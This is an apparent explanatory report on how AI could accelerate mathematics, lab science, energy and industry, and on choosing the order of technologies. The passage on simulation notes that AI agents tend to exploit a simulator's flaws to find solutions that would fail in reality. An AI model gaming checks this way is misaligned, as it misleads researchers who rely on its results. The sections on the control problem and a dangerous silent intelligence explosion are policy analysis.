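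When failed projects are the usual cause of delay, running more projects at once does bring the first success sooner. Suppose a field starts one twelve-year project a year and only one in ten works. On average, the first success comes from the tenth project, 21 years after the field began. If AI lets the field start ten projects a year with the same odds, the average wait falls to about 12.5 years, but adding more projects can't reduce it below the 12 years each one takes.

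### Mathematics as the fast case

In 2025 Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI to report on where current trends were leading. The result, *AI in 2030*, predicted this kind of split. It forecast that desk research would flourish, with more software, mathematical results and early-stage molecular biology, and that the physical parts of research would advance proportionally less than the digital parts.

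In work done at a desk, AI has already advanced faster than forecast. Epoch AI had thought AI might solve very hard mathematics tests, such as its own FrontierMath, as early as 2027. In July 2025, when Epoch launched Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, the best AI solved about 5 percent of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch had corrected the test in between, cutting Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but no correction could explain a gap that large.

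In October 2026, OpenAI moved on from test problems, which have known answers, to open questions. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the claims in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result for roughly one in eleven. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

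Many of these results still lack an independent check. About 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

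Proofs written in Lean can be checked quickly, so checking need not be the slow part of the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, ran to 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* said that checking it could take weeks. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof.

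Nobody yet understands the argument. Alpöge published no version for human readers, because the machine-written draft exceeded 250,000 pages and he had not mastered parts of it himself. The October manuscripts caused similar problems on a smaller scale. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

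A computer check also settles less if people disagree about what it checked. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the physicist Peter Woit's blog, raises a different objection to OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It argues that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof OpenAI produced.

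All this fits Jones's model well. AI now does much of the search for proofs, and Lean does much of the checking, so the remaining human tasks set the pace. Whether mathematics has become many times faster depends on what counts as progress. The number of proved theorems has multiplied, while the number that people understand and can build on has probably grown far more slowly. But AI may learn to explain its proofs too.

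Mathematics has a formal approval process, but it delays only prize money. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it pays, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians can use the theorem without waiting for the award, whereas doctors cannot prescribe a drug while its approval is pending.

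### Why laboratories are slower

A proof is finished when a checker accepts it, but a proposed material or drug still has to be tested in the laboratory. AI can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists have to make a crystal and measure its properties to find out whether the prediction was right. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as the cost of producing hypotheses approaches zero, laboratory work becomes the bottleneck. Although they work at Google DeepMind, which has good reason to be optimistic about AI in science, they expect "highly jagged" progress, with faster advances in fields where computers can check the results.

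Their examples show different kinds of limits. Particle physicists compete for time on a few enormous machines that take years to build. Magnets depend on rare earth elements from a concentrated supply chain. Clinical trials can take many years and need human volunteers, and some already stop early for lack of them. AI could worsen this shortage if it designs treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer eligible people to recruit and would take longer to fill.

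The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It grades existing research systems from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where AI conducts routine research without them. Most of the advanced systems it covers belong at level 2, where AI carries out substantial work and people verify it. Computational and formal sciences have moved up this scale faster than laboratory biology, chemistry and medicine because their results are easy to check and reproduce. This suggests where automation is easiest, but the survey does not measure how much faster any laboratory has become.

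Epoch AI concluded that AI might well contribute to medical research by 2030 but is unlikely to have led to approved products under current rules, because any drug that regulators approve by then is already in development. This argument depends on how long drugs take to develop and approve, so better AI models would hardly affect it, and it applies only to the next few years. Epoch AI noted that if AI produced a glut of promising molecules, companies and governments would have strong incentives to speed up the remaining steps, but it did not include the results of such efforts in its forecast.

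Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend the argument beyond the laboratory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful applications and adopting those applications. Methods may improve within months, but organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from an application. Where mistakes can hurt people, developers can also gather real-world experience only gradually. Self-driving car companies, for example, had to expand in stages because they needed each stage's safety record to justify the next. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades.

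Their argument is much stronger for wide use than for a first product, because a single drug company can use AI to discover a molecule before the rest of the economy adopts it. Adoption can also be quick, and Epoch AI says that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology. But people can use a chatbot without anyone's approval, so its rapid spread is little evidence of how soon a regulator would accept an AI's prediction in place of a trial.

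### Could AI do without the experiments?

Jones's model and the duration formula both assume that the necessary experiments are fixed. If Amodei is right that better science would make some of them unnecessary, AI would also shorten the fixed time. In the invented example, if researchers found an early measurement that reliably predicted patients' outcomes, and this cut the fixed part from 7 years to 3, the maximum speed-up would rise from 1.7 to 4.

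Simulation is the most obvious way to do this. Chemists already use it to study how drugs bind to proteins and to predict whether new battery materials will be stable. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to set up such simulations quickly as a first test of an idea, but they do not think simulation can replace experiments. Most simulations are crude approximations, and AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's flaws and would fail in reality. An AI that searches a billion molecules for the best simulated result may mostly find molecules that the simulation gets wrong.

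They recommend using simulations to filter candidates instead, which increases output more than it reduces delay. Suppose ten of every hundred candidate drugs would work, and a simulation can discard half of the duds without losing any of the good ones. The remaining 55 candidates still include all ten, so each trial is about 1.8 times as likely to succeed. The same number of trials then yields about 1.8 times as many drugs, but each trial takes as long as before.

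Old data has similar limits. An AI could search millions of health records for signs that a common medicine also prevents dementia, at almost no cost. But the people who took the medicine may have differed from those who didn't in ways the records don't show, and only an experiment that assigns the treatment can reliably show whether the medicine prevents dementia. The search could still help researchers decide which experiment to run first.

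The case for better experiments is stronger. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so physical measurement can become much cheaper. Robots could run laboratory procedures day and night. Research on physical systems can also move quickly, as weather forecasting shows. According to Epoch AI, AI already improves on traditional methods for forecasts from hours to weeks ahead. Forecasters have long historical records to train on and can check each forecast against the weather within days or weeks. Biologists who work with bacteria get answers nearly as fast, but those who study human ageing wait much longer. Validating a quicker measurement of ageing would itself take a full-length study, unless past studies already contain the data.

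Approval is a different kind of delay because governments choose how long it takes. Amodei can point to the COVID vaccines as an example of fast approval, and Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 explicitly assumes that the rules stay as they are. A regulator with good AI could perhaps review an application in a week. But if the application has to show that most patients are alive five years after treatment, the applicant still has to wait five years before submitting it.

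## The view that energy and physical capacity must grow first

Some people think that energy and industry must grow before AI can advance much further or achieve much outside software, because AI depends on physical resources.

This view contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that AI needs far more electricity to keep improving. The second is that many technologies will have to wait for robots and automated factories. The third is that AI will transform ordinary work before it transforms research, so a general economic upheaval would come before dramatic advances in medicine or energy.

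### How much electricity AI needs

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gives this figure in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. This is nearly the same as its April 2025 projection. Its latest outlook projects 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

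These amounts are modest globally. The IEA expects the world's electricity use to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would therefore account for about 9 percent of the increase. In the United States, though, they would account for around half of demand growth this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

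AI companies also need much of this power in a few places. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

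The computing power used to train the most powerful models grows about fivefold a year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank (IFP). The electrical power needed to train them only roughly doubles each year, partly because chips become more efficient. Epoch AI found that since 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing power doubles ten times in 70 months and electrical power seven times. Better chips account for only three of the ten doublings, so AI companies have relied mainly on using more electricity.

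### Waiting for a connection

Before a new data centre can connect to the grid, engineers simulate how it would change the flow of power at the busiest times, and the utility builds any new lines or equipment needed. American grid operators mostly handle connection requests in order of arrival. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the wait for a typical new power plant grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centres join a similar queue. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates that grid connection takes 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build the data centre itself.

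The queue overstates how much electricity data centres will eventually use. In October 2025, developers were seeking to connect data centres needing 143.5 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, where record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Developers often apply to connect the same project in several places, or apply before they have a customer. Across the United States, they have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests filed since 2000. Withdrawn requests still delay other projects, because engineers may have to redo their studies each time a developer drops out.

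Some data-centre projects are running late. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* reports that half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the American AI sector was on track to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and would struggle to get it. AI companies have a reason to stress the shortage because they would benefit from faster permits, but the delays are well documented.

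### Can AI companies buy their way out?

Ostrovsky, a writer at Epoch AI, thinks American electricity supply will probably keep up with demand from AI. He argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that energy costs little compared with chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

A rough calculation supports him. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion and draw up to 1.2 gigawatts. If it ran constantly at full power and paid the average American household rate of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $1.7 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $8.4 billion, about a sixth of the combined cost of the site and its electricity. Even free electricity would therefore cut the cost of computing by only that much, which fits Kokotajlo's 2020 impression of computing costs. But companies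 could pay double for power if that got them running a year sooner.

Some AI companies already generate their own power on site. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. Companies can also train one model across several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. They may have to do this if a training run needs 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, because the largest American power plant produces about 7.

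Flexible use might free up even more power. Grids must meet demand at the busiest hours of the year, and much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak hours, American grids would have room for another 76 gigawatts. The cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes a Duke University report with a similar estimate of roughly 100 gigawatts. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

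The argument from cost works better for one company than for the whole industry, because companies can outbid each other for gas turbines but cannot together install more than manufacturers make. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than connecting to the grid. A data centre powered this way needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects the IEA tracked had started clearing land or building. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, which is useful but far less than the industry wants.

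Forecasts for 2030 differ greatly because people disagree about how quickly suppliers can respond. Ostrovsky says AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts if the trend continues. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh corresponds to an average draw of about 108 gigawatts for all data centres worldwide, including those not used for AI. Data centres do not always run at full capacity, but that explains only part of the difference. The IEA also assumes that shortages will slow construction.

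Electricity is also only one of the shortages. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins chips together, alongside turbines, transformers and power lines. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. In China, plentiful electricity has not made up for having fewer good chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology who had toured the country's AI centres, found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". Yet Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

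Electricity will probably slow AI companies' expansion over the next few years, particularly in the United States, but not stop it. Even if they got no more power, AI would keep improving. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy efficient each year, so companies that replaced their chips could double their computing power every two years on the same supply. Better algorithms would add to that.

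### More energy or a new kind of energy

People who say that AI needs an energy breakthrough often mean only that it needs more energy, and several ways of meeting that need don't depend on a scientific discovery. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reported that the IEA expected renewables and natural gas to lead in meeting the new demand. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that data centres would lead American utilities to build mostly extra solar or mostly extra gas, depending on market conditions. Batteries can smooth out sudden changes in load, and existing nuclear reactors can run for longer. Microsoft has a 20-year deal to revive the Three Mile Island plant, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.

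A breakthrough might not even relieve the current shortage. A working fusion plant would need transformers and, unless it stood beside its customer, a grid connection, for which it would have to wait in the same queue as a solar farm. For the next few years, a reform that let useful projects skip that queue would help AI more than achieving net electricity from fusion would.

AI may do more for new energy technologies than those technologies do for AI. AI companies can speed up energy development as customers, without AI doing any research, because they have money, need steady power and may pay extra for early products. Agreements between data-centre operators and developers of small modular reactors (nuclear reactors designed for factory production) grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in about a year, according to an IEA release on Development Docket (2026). These agreements are conditional, so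 many of the reactors may never open. A data-centre operator has also signed a contract for a battery project four times larger than any before it, which the IEA thinks will help bring long-duration storage to market.

The longer AI keeps growing, the more electricity it will need. In the conservative scenario from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power available for running AI doubles every year for a decade. If chips kept becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, that would take about 35 times as much electricity by the end. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even from that level, such growth would require more than 1,000 gigawatts, about a third of the 3,200 the whole world now uses on average. Solar panels, batteries and gas turbines could in principle supply the extra, but people would have to build them far faster than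 they ever have. The claim that AI needs little new energy is therefore much more plausible for 2030 than for a full decade of explosive growth.

### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought describes how automated factories and robots could make construction that fast. It expects their growth to begin after AI has started to improve itself rapidly, and to proceed more slowly at first.

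Physical work should be harder to automate than AI research, partly because it includes a wider range of tasks. Documents and recordings show how people do office work, but collecting similar data on physical work is expensive. Friction, dirt and breakages also affect robots but not software. Robot technology improves more slowly too. Forethought estimates that algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI once it has trained it, but would need years to make a million robots even with a perfect design.

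In the first of Forethought's three stages, AI directs human workers. They might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI can advise them in real time, while other AI systems reorganise the factory. In the second, robots replace the workers and can collectively build more robots. No single robot has to copy itself if a network of factories can make every part the robots need. In the third, atomic-scale machines build things much faster, because small objects take less time to make than large ones.

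Forethought guesses that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Output might double again if office workers who had lost their jobs to AI took up manual work. Multiplying these gives 9 to 12. But top firms may do well partly because they hire the best workers, so multiplying the first two figures may count the same advantage twice. Twice as many workers would also produce less than twice as much unless they had twice as many machines. A tenfold gain seems optimistic for a stage without new robots, although a much smaller one would still be remarkable.

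### How soon robots could double

For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. The estimate assumes today's physical technology and cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to start from what factories already produce. In 2022, American manufacturers produced goods worth about 48 percent of the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that output were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in roughly two years. Forethought then supposes that very capable AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to between six months and a year. The estimate leaves out factory workers' wages, but Forethought expects round-the-clock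 operation to more than make up for this.

The other method, to which Forethought gives less weight, is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied so fast would need new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the doubling time to one or two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design might halve it.

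Both methods assume that manufacturers put all their output into growth, but they mostly make consumer goods, such as cars and fridges, and some new machines only replace worn-out ones. If half of the output went to other purposes, the two-year figure would become four. The first method also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that robots would need. The estimate falls from two years to one or less only because of an untested assumption that AI makes equipment two to four times as productive. Forethought suggests about a year in the main text, but concludes in the appendix that "a few years" is more likely than months or decades. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high, so a few years looks more defensible than one.

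The starting speed matters because later doublings would come faster. Robots should become cheaper to make as factories gain experience, and Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in their number. Suppose it takes three, and the first doublings take a year each. The first three then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on, so that the total can never exceed six years. In general:

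longest total time = 2 × doublings needed to double the growth rate × first doubling time

If the first doublings took three years each instead of one, the limit would be 18 years. Physical limits would stop the process earlier. Forethought suggests, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, that doublings might eventually take days or weeks. But the first few doublings take most of the time, so a forecast of when robots could build thousands of fusion plants depends heavily on whether the first doubling takes one year or three.

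Robots could also build power plants and chip factories. With more energy and computing power, companies could run more AI researchers and more experiments, and those researchers could then design better robots. Adding computers would also ease a limit on how far AI can improve its own software when the number of computers is fixed. But this effect might arrive late, because a chip factory is one of the most complicated things people make, and robots would probably learn to build simpler things first. Robots also would not speed up a grid connection that was delayed by paperwork.

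Forethought says that some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion begins, because researchers need large physical facilities for their experiments. This applies well to fusion and to the wide use of almost any energy technology. It doesn't apply well to most medicines, because one factory can make pills for millions of people and more robots would not shorten the trials.

### Broad automation before research

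Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict a different order of events in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They agree that AI could eventually make the economy grow around ten times faster than it does today, or more. But they expect most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs, and many of those jobs to be automated before AI can fully take over research.

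Their case about value starts with research's past contribution to growth. From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Research funded by private firms contributed only about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that publicly funded research contributed about as much, so research as a whole explains about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

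A 1 percent increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A company that could automate either would earn far more by automating ordinary work. They concede that AI used only for research would still be very valuable and could add a few percentage points to annual growth.

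To show that research is hard to automate, they took 14 tasks from an American government survey of what medical scientists do, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among these six, because scientists also have to handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and direct studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do many jobs that are more routine.

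They also doubt that AI could speed up its own development much by improving software alone, because research requires computing power for experiments, as well as ideas. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in American manufacturing at 0.7, which means that each can only partly replace the other. If the same were true of experiments and ideas in AI research, this self-improvement would fade before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

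Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as Amodei does in his. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu said they expected the economy to double every year or two, but did not expect an intelligence explosion.

The main weakness of the argument is that the size of AI's economic effects doesn't determine the order in which they arrive. Even if ordinary work produced nine tenths of AI's economic value, AI could still speed up research first. The growth figures also apply to a world in which research effort grows slowly, so they are little guide to what would happen if it grew a thousandfold. National income is also a poor measure of medical progress, because a cure for a major disease could matter enormously to patients while adding little to measured output.

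The claim about order therefore depends on how hard research is to automate. Erdil and Barnett require more automation than necessary, because AI could speed up research a great deal without doing all of it. Suppose all 14 tasks mattered equally and AI did the six that need only abstract reasoning. In Jones's model, with his usual value for bottlenecks, medical research would then go about seven times faster for the same money. If AI improved only half of the machine tasks, research would go about three times faster. Individual drugs would still take years to test, and the tasks are surely not equally important. But research could speed up substantially even if scientists still prepared the tissue samples, perhaps directed by an AI as in Forethought's first stage.

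AI research is even more likely to be an exception. AI companies understand the work, own detailed records of how their staff do it, and want to save on the high salaries they pay for it. Anthropic's ratings of Claude suggest that AI has already taken over part of this work. Erdil and Barnett could reply that Anthropic's pace has not clearly doubled, which is what they would expect if computing power were the bottleneck.

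The argument that energy and physical capacity must grow first is stronger for results that need a lot of physical work. On this view, AI will speed up science mainly by automating jobs outside research, such as building the facilities that experiments need. This is plausible for a fusion plant, which needs welders, machinists and electricians as well as physicists. It is less plausible for a new medicine, because a small team might find the molecule years before AI has changed most jobs.

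If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, many people will lose their jobs to AI before it cures a major disease or supplies cheap energy. The two expect this to change public opinion profoundly. Voters could then slow the process by opposing AI in workplaces or the data centres it needs. The IEA reports that communities are already pushing back against data-centre projects.

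## The view that the order can be chosen, including biotechnology first

Some researchers think that governments, funders and companies should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up some and slowing down others. Voters who block a data centre may also delay AI, but without caring what comes before or after it.

### Bostrom's preferred order

The philosopher Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this "differential technological development". He would slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that add to existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. Existential risk is the risk of a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

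Scientists often reply that steering is futile because somebody will develop any technology that is possible. Bostrom notes that they almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding. He grants for the sake of argument that, if research continues, people will eventually gain every important technological capability. It would still matter who developed each one, what else existed by then, and when it arrived, since a vaccine, for example, is worth far more a year before a pandemic than a year after it.

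Bostrom saw a case for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, before advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. A well-made superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not protect them from a badly made superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 5 percent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both risks, and the combined risk is 14.5 percent.

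This assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives, which Bostrom doubts. A later arrival would leave more time to solve the control problem of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend. If waiting cut the risk of superintelligence from 10 percent to 4 percent, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 8.8 percent, and that would become the preferred order. Bostrom also thought in 2014 that a ten-year delay would add very little risk by itself.

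He does not simply put biotechnology first, because his list of dangerous technologies includes synthetic biology and even tools for biomedical enhancement, although he thinks smarter people might handle AI better.

In his argument, Bostrom counts future people as much as living ones. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to hurry, since many of them will die before cures arrive. He has since written a working paper from that point of view, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes as a case for "cautious acceleration".

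### Which effects of AI come first

Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* applies the same idea to the effects of AI itself. It describes a sudden "silent intelligence explosion", a "turbocharged economy" in which AI spreads more gradually, and a third path, "epistemics first", in which AI begins by changing how people find information, predict events and make decisions together. Journalists might consult automated forecasts of political events as they now consult weather forecasts. Reliable tools of this kind could help governments see dangers sooner and perhaps agree on difficult measures, but unreliable ones could mislead people on a very large scale.

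Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and thinks the order "might be pretty malleable". Funders could make that path less likely by speeding up other uses of AI. To predict the order, Forethought would ask what capabilities each technology needs, how much investment it attracts, and how long people would take to develop and adopt it. It would also ask whether the arrival of one technology would make it likely that another already exists, and whether anyone is deliberately pushing for a particular sequence. A forecast can therefore change the order if funders read it, decide the likely order is a bad one, and push for another.

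People can adopt forecasting and coordination tools quickly because the tools are software and about a billion people already use chatbots every week. Forethought also points out that smartphones and automated translation went from niche products to wide use in less than a decade.

Policy can reverse the order in which two technologies arrive only if it shifts their dates by a combined total of more than the gap between them. If a medicine is due five years after powerful AI, delaying the AI by two years and bringing the medicine forward by two still leaves the medicine a year behind. Policy is therefore most likely to change the order of technologies that would otherwise arrive at about the same time.

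### Improving the researchers first

The most ambitious version of "biotechnology first" is to make people more intelligent before they build advanced AI. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could choose among their embryos by genetic predictions of ability, or doctors could edit an embryo's genes. Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that genetic changes might especially help research that depends more on "genius" than on money or experience. AI safety research might be of that kind.

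But smarter people would also build AI sooner. Bostrom observes that if everything sped up by the same factor, only the dates would change. Cognitive enhancement helps only if it speeds up work on safety more than work on AI, or if the critical problem needs insight more than time. He thinks the control problem does, because nobody could learn to control an intelligence explosion by trial and error.

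That argument is weaker now that researchers have capable AI models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, researchers can learn a lot from experience with these models, and gaining that experience takes time even for brilliant people.

The dates are an even bigger problem. A child from an embryo selected at the start of 2027 would be born that autumn and turn 25 in late 2052, which is early to expect much original research. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. In Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040* (2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. At the slow end, AGI is 30 years away, according to the title of Erdil and Besiroglu's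 podcast. These forecasts concern different kinds of AI, but the differences hardly matter for a wait this long.

| Forecast | AI arrives | Child's age | Years until the child is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, latest date | January 2028 | A few months | 25 |
| *AI 2040*, without the agreement | 2030 | 2 or 3 | 22 |
| *AI 2040*, with the agreement | 2040 | 12 or 13 | 12 |
| AGI 30 years away | About 2055 | 27 or 28 | None |

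Even with a ten-year international delay, the first of these children would not have finished secondary school. They would have time to contribute only under the slowest forecast, and then only for two or three years. A handful of gifted 25-year-olds would also achieve little, so many parents would have to make this choice almost immediately. Better AI could help scientists find the relevant genes sooner, but the children would take just as long to grow up.

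A treatment for adults would avoid the wait. Kokotajlo mentions drugs, better education, and medicine that extends the years in which researchers do their best work. But as of 2020, he knew of no field in which existing "study drugs" such as modafinil had substantially sped up progress. A much better drug is possible, but it would have to pass its own trials, and companies developing AI could use it too. If AGI is decades away, enhancement could help science before AGI arrives, but on the shorter forecasts, enhancement is not a realistic way to prepare for AGI.

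### Copying the brain

Brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain into software. Researchers would have to scan the brain in enough detail to build a working model of its cells and connections, then run that model on a computer. An emulated scientist might think faster than the original, and a laboratory could run many copies without waiting for children to grow up.

How sudden the change would be depends on which of the three requirements is met last. If it is computing, the first emulations will be expensive. Suppose running one costs $1 million a year and the price halves every two years. A laboratory with $1 billion a year could run 1,000 emulations at first and about a million after twenty years, which would give society two decades to adapt. But if computing had already become that cheap before anyone had a working model, the same laboratory could run a million in its first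 year. The change could be just as sudden if scanning came last, because one good scan is enough for any number of copies.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his discussion of whether brain emulation should come before AI. People understand the behaviour of human minds better than that of an unfamiliar AI, and an emulation might inherit human values. But human values are not always admirable, and an emulation could do useful work before it was accurate enough to preserve them. Bostrom also worries that emulation research would produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person. Funders who tried to speed up emulation might then get a less predictable kind of AI first.

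Emulation might also only postpone the problem, because emulated researchers could go on to build superintelligence. That second transition might be gentler, since the emulations would already be fast and numerous. Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he is unsure whether it would make the two together safer. The question is fairly academic for now, because AI already does a good deal of AI research and nobody has emulated a human brain.

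### Do competition and profit decide the order?

The main objection to all these plans is that nobody can choose the order. Companies develop what is profitable, and countries develop what they fear others will have. Bostrom gives the example of a technology that brings its inventor a small benefit but does everyone a larger harm. A country that expects someone else to develop it anyway would suffer the harm regardless, so it may as well take the benefit.

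AI companies seem to be in this position. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had polled about a hundred people at a talk, roughly 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or about one month. A show of hands at one talk is weak evidence, but many of those voting had inside knowledge of the companies.

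Governments may be no more willing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

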